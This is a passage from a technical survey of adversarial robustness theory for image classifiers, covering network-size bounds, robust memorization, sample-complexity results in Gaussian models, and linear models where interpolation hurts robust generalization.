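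The rule is perfectly accurate and robust, so Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, and that current training methods are at fault. But the rule uses A and B, which contain every image that could occur. Replacing them with the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is robust around each training image but often misclassifies new images, because the nearest training image in pixel space often belongs to a different class.

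The formula also doesn't show how many weights a network needs to compute it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin et al., 2022) bounds that number separately for training images and for new ones.

### Fitting the training images

For n training points whose classes lie at least 2ρ apart, and an attack radius below ρ/2, Li and colleagues prove that some ReLU network classifies every point correctly under every allowed perturbation with at most

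$$O\big(nd\,\log(d/\varepsilon)+n\,\mathrm{polylog}(n/\varepsilon)\big)$$

weights, where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. They also prove that a family of networks able to do this for every such dataset needs at least of order √(nd) weights. For comparison, memorizing n separated points without an attacker takes only about √n weights, so robustness raises the minimum by a factor of at least about √d.

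For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, nd is about 154 million, and the logarithmic factor multiplies that by about 11. At the low end, √(nd) is about 12,400 and √n is about 224. These figures ignore the constants in the theorems. The theorem does not cover SVHN at the usual radius, because ε = 0.031 exceeds ρ/2 = 0.0235.

The networks in robust overfitting experiments lie between the two bounds. A PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, a Wide ResNet-28-10 about 36 million and a Wide ResNet-34-10 about 46 million. All three have fewer than nd/3 weights, yet the largest can fit CIFAR-10 almost completely under attack. The upper bound covers arbitrary labels on arbitrary separated points, but images of one class share features, so the same weights can help fit many images.

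### Robust test error can require exponential size

To classify new images robustly, the network has to follow the distance rule everywhere, not just near the n training points. Li and colleagues show that about (ρ − ε)^(−d) weights are enough for any two separated classes. For CIFAR-10's values of ρ, ε and d, this is more than 10^3,400 weights.

Exponential size can also be necessary. The first case considered assumes only that the classes are separated. Even clean classification can then require exponentially many weights, because the classes can form any pattern. Real networks classify clean images well, so this case is too pessimistic. The second case is therefore data that a flat boundary separates perfectly, where an efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier with clean error β from about d/β² examples.

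Their main theorem is that even linearly separable data can require a network whose size is exponential in the dimension d. For every attack radius ε below ρ, there are two linearly separable classes in [0,1]^d, at least 2ρ apart, on which every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/(2ρ))^((d−1)/6) weights has a robust test error above a fixed positive constant. This holds for any data distribution that does not give some regions far too little weight.

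The proof uses the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. The steps below are for the per-pixel attack and evenly distributed data.

1. Let K be the largest whole number not above 1/(2ρ), and let each of the first d − 1 coordinates take the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. This gives G = K^(d−1) grid positions, which are at least 2ρ apart.
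2. Give each position a label φ of +1 or −1, in any pattern. Place one data point at each position, and set its last coordinate to 1/2 + tφ, where t is much smaller than ε. The plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2 separates the two classes.
3. The attacker can move every point onto that plane, because t is smaller than ε. A robust network must therefore return the label φ at the midpoint of each position, where the last coordinate no longer gives any clue.
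4. Suppose that networks with W weights can do this for every pattern. Together they label the G midpoints in all 2^G possible ways, so the VC dimension is at least G.
5. Different patterns may need different architectures. A single network with about W³ weights contains all of them as special cases, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of weights. So G is at most about W⁶, and W is at least about K^((d−1)/6).

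This version assumes that the networks make no mistakes. If they may fail on 10% of the positions, they no longer produce every labelling, and Li and colleagues count the labellings that remain. For each pattern, some network still labels 0.9G midpoints correctly, and so also every set of G/2 midpoints among them. At most 2^(G/2) patterns agree on any one labelled set of that size. Summing over all 2^G patterns and dividing by the number of sets shows that some set of G/2 midpoints receives at least

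$$\frac{2^{G/2}\binom{0.9G}{G/2}}{\binom{G}{G/2}}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{2(0.9G-0.5G)}{G-0.5G}\right)^{G/2}=1.6^{\,G/2}$$

different labellings. A family with a small VC dimension cannot produce so many. The VC dimension must be at least 0.05G, so the bound remains exponential in d. The argument also covers other kinds of model, as long as their VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

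With CIFAR-10's separation, K is 4. This gives 4 grid positions in two dimensions, 262,144 in ten, and about 10^1,849 in 3,072. For 3,072 dimensions, the theorem requires about 10^308 weights, again ignoring constants.

### Would real images be this hard?

The data in the proof are linearly separable only through a cue much weaker than the attack. Once the attacker removes that cue, the data reduce to a grid with an arbitrary label at each position, unrelated to the labels at neighbouring positions. With real images, by contrast, knowing the labels of some cats helps to recognize others.

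On such data, even a network of unlimited size would fail. If the labels are random, 50,000 training examples reveal at most 50,000 of the 10^1,849 entries, and any learner has to guess the rest. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves a related result, the "No Free Robustness" theorem, for a family of distributions in which one coordinate always reveals the label. For each distribution, a perfectly robust classifier exists and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but the data are not enough to learn the robust classifier.

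The same paper cites human vision as proof that robust classifiers for natural images exist, since people recognize objects accurately and small perturbations don't change what they see. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections. If human vision is as robust as it seems, classifying natural images robustly takes far fewer than 10^308 weights.

The theorem's bound also does not depend on the perturbation radius ε, because t is chosen after ε in the proof. The bound therefore holds even for arbitrarily weak attacks, whereas robust overfitting in real networks is slight at small radii.

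### Images on a low-dimensional surface

Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe an MNIST digit, although it has 784 pixels. They therefore also study data on a smooth surface (a manifold) with k dimensions inside the d-dimensional space. There a robust network needs at most about

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho-\varepsilon}\right)^{k'}\quad\text{weights, with } k' \text{ of order } k\log d,$$

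and in the worst case at least about

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\rho\sqrt{d/k}}\right)^{k/2}.$$

Both bounds grow roughly exponentially in k instead of d, but in practice they are too far apart to be of much use. At CIFAR-10's separation, the lower bound exceeds 1 only if k is above about 138. It is about 110 million weights at k = 200 and about 10^70 at k = 500. The upper bound is already about 10^230 at k = 10, if k′ equals k log d exactly. Whether 46 million weights are enough depends on the true dimension of natural images and on constants the theorem does not supply.

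The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, but PGD changes pixels in any direction that raises the loss, and the result need not look like a natural image. A network that is robust only to changes along the surface may still be vulnerable to PGD.

### A clean classifier with a patch around each training image

So a network of moderate size can fit the training images under attack, but may be unable to represent a robust rule. Li and Li describe a network between these two cases, which is robust on training images, accurate on new clean images, and not robust on new images. They assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart and that some network $f_{clean}$ with polynomially many weights in d classifies clean images almost perfectly but fails on perturbed ones. Let B(xᵢ, ε) be the set of inputs within ε of the training image xᵢ, and let I[·] be 1 when the condition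 in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Their classifier is

$$f_S(x)=f_{clean}(x)\Big(1-I\big[x\in\textstyle\bigcup_i B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big]\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,I\big[x\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big].$$

Within ε of a training image, the function returns that image's label, and everywhere else it returns the output of $f_{clean}$. It therefore has zero robust training error, which makes it an example of robust memorization. If a new image is more than 2ε from every training image, the attacker cannot reach any of the regions around the training images, so the attack succeeds exactly when it succeeds against $f_{clean}$.

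Each patch costs few weights. If u is the distance from x to the training image and τ is a small number, two ReLU units compute

$$\frac{\max(0,\varepsilon+\tau-u)-\max(0,\varepsilon-u)}{\tau},$$

which is 1 when u is at most ε and 0 when u is at least ε + τ. Computing u takes about d weights, up to logarithmic factors, because ReLU units can also form absolute values and maxima. The n patches together cost about nd weights. Li and Li arrive at this ordering:

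$$\underbrace{\text{clean}}_{\mathrm{poly}(d)}\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\text{clean + robust memorization}}_{\mathrm{poly}(d)+\tilde O(nd)}\;\ll\;\underbrace{\text{robust}}_{\Omega(\exp(d))},$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The last entry is a worst case, which extends the theorem of Li and colleagues from linearly separable data to any data with a clean classifier of polynomial size.

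The proof sketch has a small flaw. It treats the patches as disjoint, but the separation assumption guarantees this only for images of opposite classes. Two nearly identical images of the same class can have overlapping patches, and the version of the formula that the proof turns into a network can then return the wrong sign. Limiting $f_{clean}$ to values between −1 and 1 and adding 2yᵢ inside each patch gives the right sign in every case, with a network of about the same size.

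To see whether trained networks resemble this construction, Li and Li measured how much the loss can change near training images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the loss was flat within the training radius and rose sharply outside it. As training went on, the loss within that radius became flatter around training images but steeper around CIFAR-10 test images. Flatness around the training images is almost guaranteed once the network fits them under attack, so the contrast with the test images is better evidence for memorization.

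But adversarial training must do more than add patches to an ordinary classifier. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 93.8% clean and 0% robust accuracy on test images. Adding patches would leave its robust test accuracy at about zero, whereas adversarial training reached 43.5%, so the adversarially trained network must have learned a partly robust rule as well as memorizing its training images.

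### Widening a network on CIFAR-10

Li and Li also varied the size of the network, multiplying the number of channels in a 34-layer Wide ResNet by 1, 2, 5 or 10. They trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives each network's approximate number of weights, its accuracies in percent and the resulting gap.

| Width | Weights (millions) | Share of nd | Clean test | Robust test | Robust training | Robust gap (points) |
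|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.3% | 82.56 | 43.39 | 64.19 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2% | 84.92 | 43.74 | 79.82 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.5% | 85.83 | 46.25 | 97.37 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 30% | 86.05 | 50.08 | 99.57 | 49.5 |

From width 1 to width 5, robust training accuracy rises by 33 points and robust test accuracy by less than 3. The ordering predicts this, since robustly memorizing the training images takes far fewer weights than representing a robust rule. The table also shows that nd is a high estimate of the weights needed for memorization, because 12 million weights fit 97% of the training images.

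Increasing the width from 5 to 10 raises robust test accuracy by another 3.8 points and slightly narrows the gap. If robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 required exponentially many weights, a fourfold increase would probably not help much. A worst-case bound allows such gains on easier data but cannot explain them.

Li and Li adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, multiplying its size by up to 16. At 1, 4 and 8 times the original size, the network gave every image the same label, with 11.35% test accuracy, although ordinary training at these sizes produced an accurate clean classifier. At 12 times the original size, robust training accuracy was 99.3% and robust test accuracy was 78.0%. At 16 times, they were 99.5% and 83.4%. Adversarial training therefore worked only above a minimum size, which in this experiment was between 8 and 12 times the original.

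Li and Li report one set of accuracies per network, so the experiment shows how the gap depends on size but not whether robust test error rose late in training. The construction also does not show that training finds such a network, a question they study separately in a small convolutional model.

### The law of robustness

The quantity nd also appears in a result about smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 paper *A universal law of robustness via isoperimetry* concerns networks that fit their training data. As Li and colleagues summarize it, a network with W weights that fits n points in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant Λ of at least about

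$$\Lambda\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{W}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here Λ is the most that the output can change per unit change in the input. The proof requires a condition on the data called isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data, for example. Under this condition, keeping Λ bounded as the dataset grows requires at least about nd weights, many more than the n or so that are enough to fit the labels.

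For CIFAR-10, the square root is about 3.7 for a PreActResNet-18 and 1.8 for a Wide ResNet-34-10. The constant in front is unknown, so only the ratio of these two values is meaningful. Quadrupling the number of weights halves the lower limit on Λ. This fits the observation that wider networks are more robust, but the networks may be far above the limit.

The law bounds Λ, which is a different quantity from robust test error. A large Λ means the output changes quickly somewhere, possibly far from any image, and a small Λ does not guarantee correct predictions on new images. Li and colleagues note this difference, and Bubeck and Sellke left the link to robust generalization as an open problem.

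More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, attempt to supply that link for regression with squared loss. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels and R the average clean training loss. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the network's output moves by at most Λε, so the average robust training loss is at most (√R + Λε)². No predictor can have an expected test loss below v. Therefore

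$$\text{robust generalization gap}\;\ge\;v-\big(\sqrt R+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

For a network that fits its labels exactly, the gap is at least v − Λ²ε², so a smooth network that has memorized noisy labels must do much worse on new data than on its training data. But this bound is largest at ε = 0, where there is no attack, and shrinks as ε grows, so it describes ordinary overfitting to noise.

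More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower bound on Λ. Over all Λ-Lipschitz functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Over only the functions with low robust loss, the bound also depends on ε, but it is useful only when n^(−1/d) is small, and for CIFAR-10 it is 0.996. Neither bound contains the number of weights, which More and colleagues note would enter only with a further assumption on the data, such as isoperimetry. So the theory does not yet connect network size to robust test error on images.

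### Smooth targets need fewer weights

The exponential bound relies on labels that change arbitrarily from one grid position to the next. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, consider the opposite case, in which the probability of each class varies smoothly from image to image. They also assume that the classes are separated, the perturbation radius is small enough, and the probability of either class is always at least a fixed distance from one half. Under these conditions, infinitely many networks fit the training data almost perfectly under attack and still have low robust test error. If the probability is smooth enough, a number of weights proportional to n is sufficient.

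This contradicts the idea that fitting perturbed training data must ruin robustness on new data. How relevant it is to images depends on how much smoothness is "enough". A classical rule of approximation theory is that a network needs about 10^(d/s) weights to approximate, to accuracy 0.1, a function of d variables with s well-behaved derivatives. For d = 3,072, 50,000 weights are enough only if the function has about 650 such derivatives. Nobody knows whether the probability that an image shows a cat varies that smoothly with its pixels.

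The assumptions also require the images to be spread over a region of pixel space in a way comparable to a uniform distribution. This excludes data on a low-dimensional surface, where images seem to lie. Shi and colleagues point out that the robust networks of Li and colleagues are unrelated to those that adversarial training learns from a sample, since Li and colleagues' construction never uses the training data. Shi and colleagues' construction does use it, but like the others it proves only that a good network exists. Gradient descent could still end at one of the many networks that fit the training images equally well and fail on new ones.

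Shi and colleagues also state that a "robust generalization gap" is inevitable. They mean that robust test error is never lower than clean test error, which is true of every classifier and unrelated to the gap between training and test error.

### One size, several test errors

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy drops because networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. But a limit on what a network can represent applies to every setting of its weights. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the network had as many weights at its best epoch as at the end of training, so lack of capacity cannot explain the rise in robust test error between those two points.

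The patch construction does not make robust test error rise either. Adding a patch around a training image leaves the classifier unchanged everywhere else, so each new patch lowers robust training error without changing robust test error. The test error would rise only if fitting the training images damaged the rule that the network applies between them, and $f_S$ keeps the patches separate from that rule by design.

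Other changes can also raise robust accuracy without enlarging the network. In the baselines for the Moreau-envelope experiments, extra unlabelled training images alone raised it by more than seven points. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout cut the robust generalization gap of adversarial training from 25.7 to 6.5 points and raised robust test accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust test accuracy of the most strongly regularized version of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not help plain adversarial training, where robust accuracy went from 43.5% to 43.1%.

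Part of the error that remains at the best checkpoint could still come from having too few weights. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of their datasets, to show that neural networks can represent such classifiers. These networks don't rule out a shortage of weights, because a network of moderate size can be robust on any fixed set of separated images, including the test set, by memorizing it. Convincing evidence would require a network that stays robust on images collected after it was trained.

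## How much data robust classification needs in Gaussian models

A learner can also fail because it has too few examples, even when a very small classifier would be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a model in which a linear classifier with one weight per input value is both accurate and robust. In that model, whether a learner can find that classifier depends on the number of training examples.

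### The model and its robust error

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input drawn from N(yθ, σ²I). In this section θ is the mean of the +1 class, not the weights of a network. Each of the d input values has independent noise of standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry has size 1.

By the closed form for linear classifiers, the attack succeeds exactly when the margin y w·x is at most ε‖w‖₁. The margin has a normal distribution with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which gives

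$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

If d = 10,000, θ is all ones, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the classifier w = θ has a clean error of Φ(−20) and a robust error of Φ(−10), both practically zero. So a robust classifier exists, and the learner has to estimate θ well enough to find one.

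### One example or ten

The simplest estimate is the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label:

$$w=\bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

The table applies the formula to this classifier, using the expected sizes of the three quantities.

| n | w·θ | ε‖w‖₁ | σ‖w‖₂ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,345 | 2,550 | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
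| 5 | 10,000 | 9,798 | 1,225 | practically 0 | 43.5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,529 | 935 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

The 43.5% robust error varies by about 6 points with the draw of the five training examples. The classifier labels those examples correctly under attack, so its robust generalization gap is about 43 points, while its clean error is negligible. Deep networks on CIFAR-10 show a similar combination of a large robust generalization gap and low clean error.

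Each weight is 1 plus noise of size σ/√n. On a new clean input, the noise in the 10,000 weights has random signs and mostly cancels. The attack chooses the perturbation of each coordinate based on the sign of its weight, so the noise adds up in ‖w‖₁. If the noise dominates, the attack outweighs the signal until n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ², which is 4 in the example.

The dimension d affects this threshold only through σ, because in higher dimensions one example can give good clean accuracy despite more noise. The clean error from one example is roughly Φ(−√d/σ²), so it stays small when σ is at most a modest multiple of d^(1/4). When σ is of order d^(1/4), robustness needs on the order of ε²√d examples.

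Schmidt and colleagues prove bounds for both clean and robust error. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. For ε up to 1/4, the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error with order ε²√d examples. Their constants are loose. They require σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, which is 0.31 at d = 10,000. At that dimension and ε = 1/4, their bound uses 400 examples, although the exact formula shows that one is enough. The worked example's noise and radius both exceed these limits.

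### A lower bound for every learner

Other methods might need fewer examples than averaging, so Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any learning method, linear or not. In the proof, they draw θ at random from N(0, I).

1. After n examples, everything the learner can know about θ is a normal distribution centred at m = n z̄/(n + σ²).
2. As far as the learner can tell, new +1 examples scatter around m and new −1 examples scatter around −m, with the same spread.
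3. If every entry of m is at most ε in size, the attacker may subtract m from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero.
4. No classifier can separate two identical distributions, so it is wrong half the time on average.

The attack uses only the training data and applies the same shift to every example in a class, so it works against every model trained on those data. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of one half, so the bound cannot be higher.

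The entries of m have standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)). The expected robust error is therefore at least

$$\frac12\,P\!\left(\max_j|v_j|\le \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n+\sigma^2}{n}}\right),$$

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal variables. This is practically one half whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d). With σ of order d^(1/4), every learner needs at least order ε²√d/log d examples, which matches the upper bound up to the logarithm. (Some later papers cite the requirement as order d, which is too high.)

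The bound is uninformative in the worked example, because with n = 1 the limit inside the probability is 2.55, and 10,000 normal draws almost always include a larger value. The proof counts only cases where every entry of m is at most ε, although an attacker who could cancel 99% of the entries would still do great damage. At σ = 8 the limit rises to 4.03, and any learner with one example has an expected robust error of at least 29%, while the averaging classifier's clean error is about 6%.

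The bound requires θ to be random, so that the learner has no prior knowledge of it. A learner who knew that all entries of θ were equal could set all its weights equal, use one labelled example to choose their sign, and almost certainly be robust. Schmidt and colleagues note that convolutional layers already build some prior knowledge into image classifiers, and suggest that adding more could help.

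The theorem's sample sizes do not transfer directly to images. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, far below the 50,000 training images, so the theorem, taken literally, predicts no shortage of data. At most the ratio carries over, in which case robust classification may need up to about 55 times as many examples as clean classification. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for natural images.

### Black-and-white data

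The number of examples needed also depends on the noise distribution. In another model from the same paper, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need order √d examples, up to a logarithm, to be robust at the radii where they can be. But for any ε below 1 the attacker cannot change the sign of an input value, so rounding each value back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack. A classifier that rounds first is therefore robust after one example.

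Schmidt and colleagues tested thresholding on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. When trained without adversarial examples, it came close to the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, choosing the best training radius and network size for each subset. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more training images than reaching it on clean test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a wide residual network fitted the perturbed training images but reached only 47% robust test accuracy, then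 the best published figure. These experiments, which appeared two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, show a gap that depends on sample size.

### Inputs without labels

The lower bound counts labelled examples, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, show that labels are not what is scarce. If an attack succeeds, either the classifier was already wrong on the clean input or the perturbation changed its prediction. Hence

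$$\text{robust error}\le \text{clean error}+P\big(\text{some allowed perturbation changes the prediction}\big).$$

The last term involves no labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled inputs. However, the term is defined on the true distribution, so the theorem does not show how many unlabelled inputs this takes.

In the Gaussian model, one labelled example and order d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ε up to 1/2 and large enough d. The method looks for the unit vector v along which the unlabelled inputs spread the most. The average of (v·x)² is σ² + (v·θ)², whatever the label, so the spread is greatest along θ. The labelled example then determines which end of this direction to label +1.

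Zhai and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Uesato and colleagues, who prove a similar result for self-training, in which a first classifier labels the extra inputs. The worked example shows why this works. One labelled example gives a classifier with a clean error of 0.004%. If it labels nine more inputs, the chance of any mistake is about 0.04%, and averaging all ten then gives the same 0.4% robust error as ten labelled examples. So in this example nine unlabelled inputs, far fewer than d, can replace nine labelled ones. The method depends on high clean accuracy at the start, which takes few labelled examples in this model.

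### When more data widens a gap

The results so far concern error rates and involve no training loss. The next results use the linear loss −y w·x, with every weight kept between −1 and 1 (any other limit only rescales the results). Without a limit the loss would have no minimum, because doubling a w with negative average loss makes that loss twice as negative.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, use this loss to compare an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one. Their gap is the difference in clean test loss between the two classifiers, so it measures how much adversarial training raises the loss on clean data, not the robust generalization gap.

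Under the linear loss, each weight can be solved for separately. Ordinary training sets w_j to the sign of z̄_j, the average of the j-th input value. Adversarial training minimizes −w_j z̄_j + ε|w_j|, so it sets w_j to the sign of z̄_j only if |z̄_j| exceeds ε. Otherwise it sets w_j to zero, because the attack would increase the loss by at least as much as a nonzero weight could reduce it.

The table gives the gap for a single input value with θ = 1 and σ = 2.

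| n | Gap at ε = 0.5 | Gap at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.380 |
| 16 | 0.115 | 0.796 |
| 64 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

With very few examples, both classifiers are nearly guessing, so adversarial training can lose little accuracy. More examples make ordinary training reliable. If ε is below θ, adversarial training catches up once the average settles above ε. If ε exceeds θ, the average settles inside the range that adversarial training discards, and the accuracy gap grows towards its maximum.

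Chen and colleagues prove that when all input values have the same mean θ₀, the gap rises until n is of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\theta_0}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\theta_0}$$

and then falls, provided ε is below θ₀. This turning point moves towards infinity as ε approaches θ₀. For ε above θ₀ the gap always rises.

The published formulas contain a slip. Their limit of 2θ₀ per input value corresponds to weights of the wrong sign where the exact minimum is zero. Correcting this halves the gap at every n but does not change when the gap rises or falls.

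The slip matters more for a follow-up by Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. According to the summary in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020), the test error of an adversarially trained classifier in the same setting can fall steadily as n grows, fall and then rise, or fall, rise and fall again, depending on ε. With the exact weights and equal means, the clean test loss falls steadily for every ε below θ₀, so the third pattern does not occur. It can still occur when some input values have means above ε and others below, because the classifier discards the weak ones before it comes to rely on the strong ones. The fall followed by a rise still occurs after the correction. At ε = 1.5 in the table's setting, the clean loss goes from −0.30 with one example to −0.32 with two and back up to −0.02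 with 64.

Chen and colleagues also simulated one-dimensional linear regression with squared loss and no limit on the weight. With normally distributed inputs, the gap grew with the number of examples over the whole range they tested, up to 20, even at ε = 0.05. With whole-number inputs from a shifted Poisson distribution with mean 6, the gap shrank for ε up to 6 and grew for larger ε. The gap can therefore grow without the linear loss, although the exact thresholds require it.

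### When adversarial training overfits more

The same weights also determine the gap between training and test loss. Hayes (2020) calculates this gap in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* because a large gap lets an outsider guess whether an image was in the training set. Hayes uses the clean loss, but under the linear loss the attack adds the same ε‖w‖₁ to the training and test loss, so the result is also the robust generalization gap, measured in loss.

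Write s = σ/√n for the noise in z̄_j, and φ for the standard normal density. With the exact weights, each input value with mean θ contributes

$$\text{ordinary: }\;2s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{s}\right),\qquad \text{adversarial: }\;s\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-\varepsilon}{s}\right)+\phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+\varepsilon}{s}\right)\right].$$

The gap comes from weights that a little noise can switch. Ordinary training switches a weight when the sample average crosses zero, while adversarial training switches it when the average crosses ε or −ε. A radius below θ moves a switching point closer to θ, the value around which the average varies. For θ = σ = 1 and n = 10, the gap at ε = 0.5 is about 21 times as large as in ordinary training. At ε = 2 it is only half as large, because the nearest switching point is again 1 away from θ and the other is much farther.

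With fewer than σ²/θ² examples, adversarial training overfits less than ordinary training at every radius. Hayes also derives a negative gap for ε above 2θ, but that result comes from weights with the wrong sign. The exact weights never give a negative gap.

Experiments with ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit the general pattern. On small subsets, the loss gap after adversarial training at 8/255 was no larger than after ordinary training. With more images, the gap shrank faster for the ordinarily trained networks.

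Loss and error can behave very differently in these models. In a 100-dimensional simulation by Hayes, the clean test error was zero given more than two training examples, with or without adversarial training, but a gap in loss remained. The other paper by Hayes argues that the Gaussian model can be misleading. With one input value and ε greater than θ, gradient descent drives the weight back and forth across zero. Each step from below zero raises the weight by an average of α(ε + θ), and each step from above lowers it by only α(ε − θ), so it is positive most of the time. Since accuracy depends only on the weight's sign, the classifier usually ends up as accurate as possible. In the simulation, its accuracy at ε = 20 was 84.06%, against a maximum of 84.13%, even though an attack this strong in effect reverses most of the training labels. Deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not tolerate such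 strong attacks.

### Sample size and training time

The Gaussian results explain why a robust generalization gap exists at finite n and why extra inputs, labeled or unlabeled, shrink it. They don't explain robust overfitting, which develops over epochs of training on a fixed dataset, because they compare classifiers trained on different amounts of data and the averaging classifier isn't trained in epochs.

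Under the linear loss, suppose gradient descent on the full training set starts at w = 0 and takes small steps. Each weight whose average z̄_j exceeds ε in size then grows at a constant rate proportional to |z̄_j| − ε, and the others stay at about zero. The direction of w never changes, so without a limit on the weights the robust test error stays the same after the first step.

With the limit, the robust error does rise. In the worked example with ten training points, the early classifier has a robust error of about 0.07%, lower than that of the plain average. The largest weights then stop growing at the limit, while those that barely passed the threshold grow until they are just as large, and the robust error ends at about 11%. The adversarial training loss falls throughout, although the robust training error is zero from the start.

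This resembles robust overfitting because continued training gives increasing influence to input values that carry mostly noise. But the cause is a weight limit that the usual training recipes do not impose, and the calculation has no equivalent of a drop in the learning rate.

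## Linear models in which fitting the adversarial data completely does harm

In the Gaussian calculation at the end of the previous section, robust error rose late in training only because the weights reached an artificial limit. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, study linear models without such a limit. They compare models that fit their training data completely with models kept from doing so by a penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The latter do better under attack, even when every training label is correct.

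### Regression with perfect labels

In their regression problem, each input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is y = w\*·x for a fixed vector w\* of length 1. The ratio d/n stays fixed as d and n grow. The attacker may add any vector r of length at most ε at right angles to w\*, so the correct label never changes. Donhauser and colleagues call such perturbations consistent. The robust test loss is the expected largest squared error (w·(x + r) − w\*·x)² over these perturbations.

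Let w⊥ be the part of the learned weights w at right angles to w\*. The attacker's best move is to push along w⊥, which increases the size of every error by ε‖w⊥‖. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$\text{robust loss}=\|w-w^*\|^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w_\perp\|\,\|w-w^*\|+\varepsilon^2\|w_\perp\|^2 .$$

The learner uses ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error on clean inputs plus a penalty λ‖w‖². As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the shortest w that fits every label exactly. Gradient descent without a penalty, started from zero, converges to the same w. Adversarial training would not suit this comparison. If the attacker is unrestricted, the training loss (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)² can never reach zero, so a complete fit is impossible, and training against a consistent attacker would reveal the direction of w\*.

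The theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives the limit of the robust loss for every λ. For the complete fit it has a simple form, because w is then the projection of w\* onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. Its component along w\* is n/d, and ‖w⊥‖² is (n/d)(1 − n/d). The robust loss is therefore

$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\Big(1+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi d}}+\varepsilon^2\frac nd\Big).$$

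The table gives the theorem's values at ε = 0.4, the radius used in the paper's figures. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.

| d/n | Clean loss, complete fit | Robust loss, complete fit | Robust loss, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

At d/n = 4, the complete fit recovers only a quarter of w\* and adds spurious weights with Euclidean norm 0.43. Under attack, it does worse than a model that ignores its input. A penalty of strength λ shrinks the spurious weights faster than the useful ones. Both kinds of error raise the clean loss equally, so without label noise that loss is lowest with no penalty. Spurious weights raise the robust loss more than missing signal does, so the robust loss is lowest at some positive λ.

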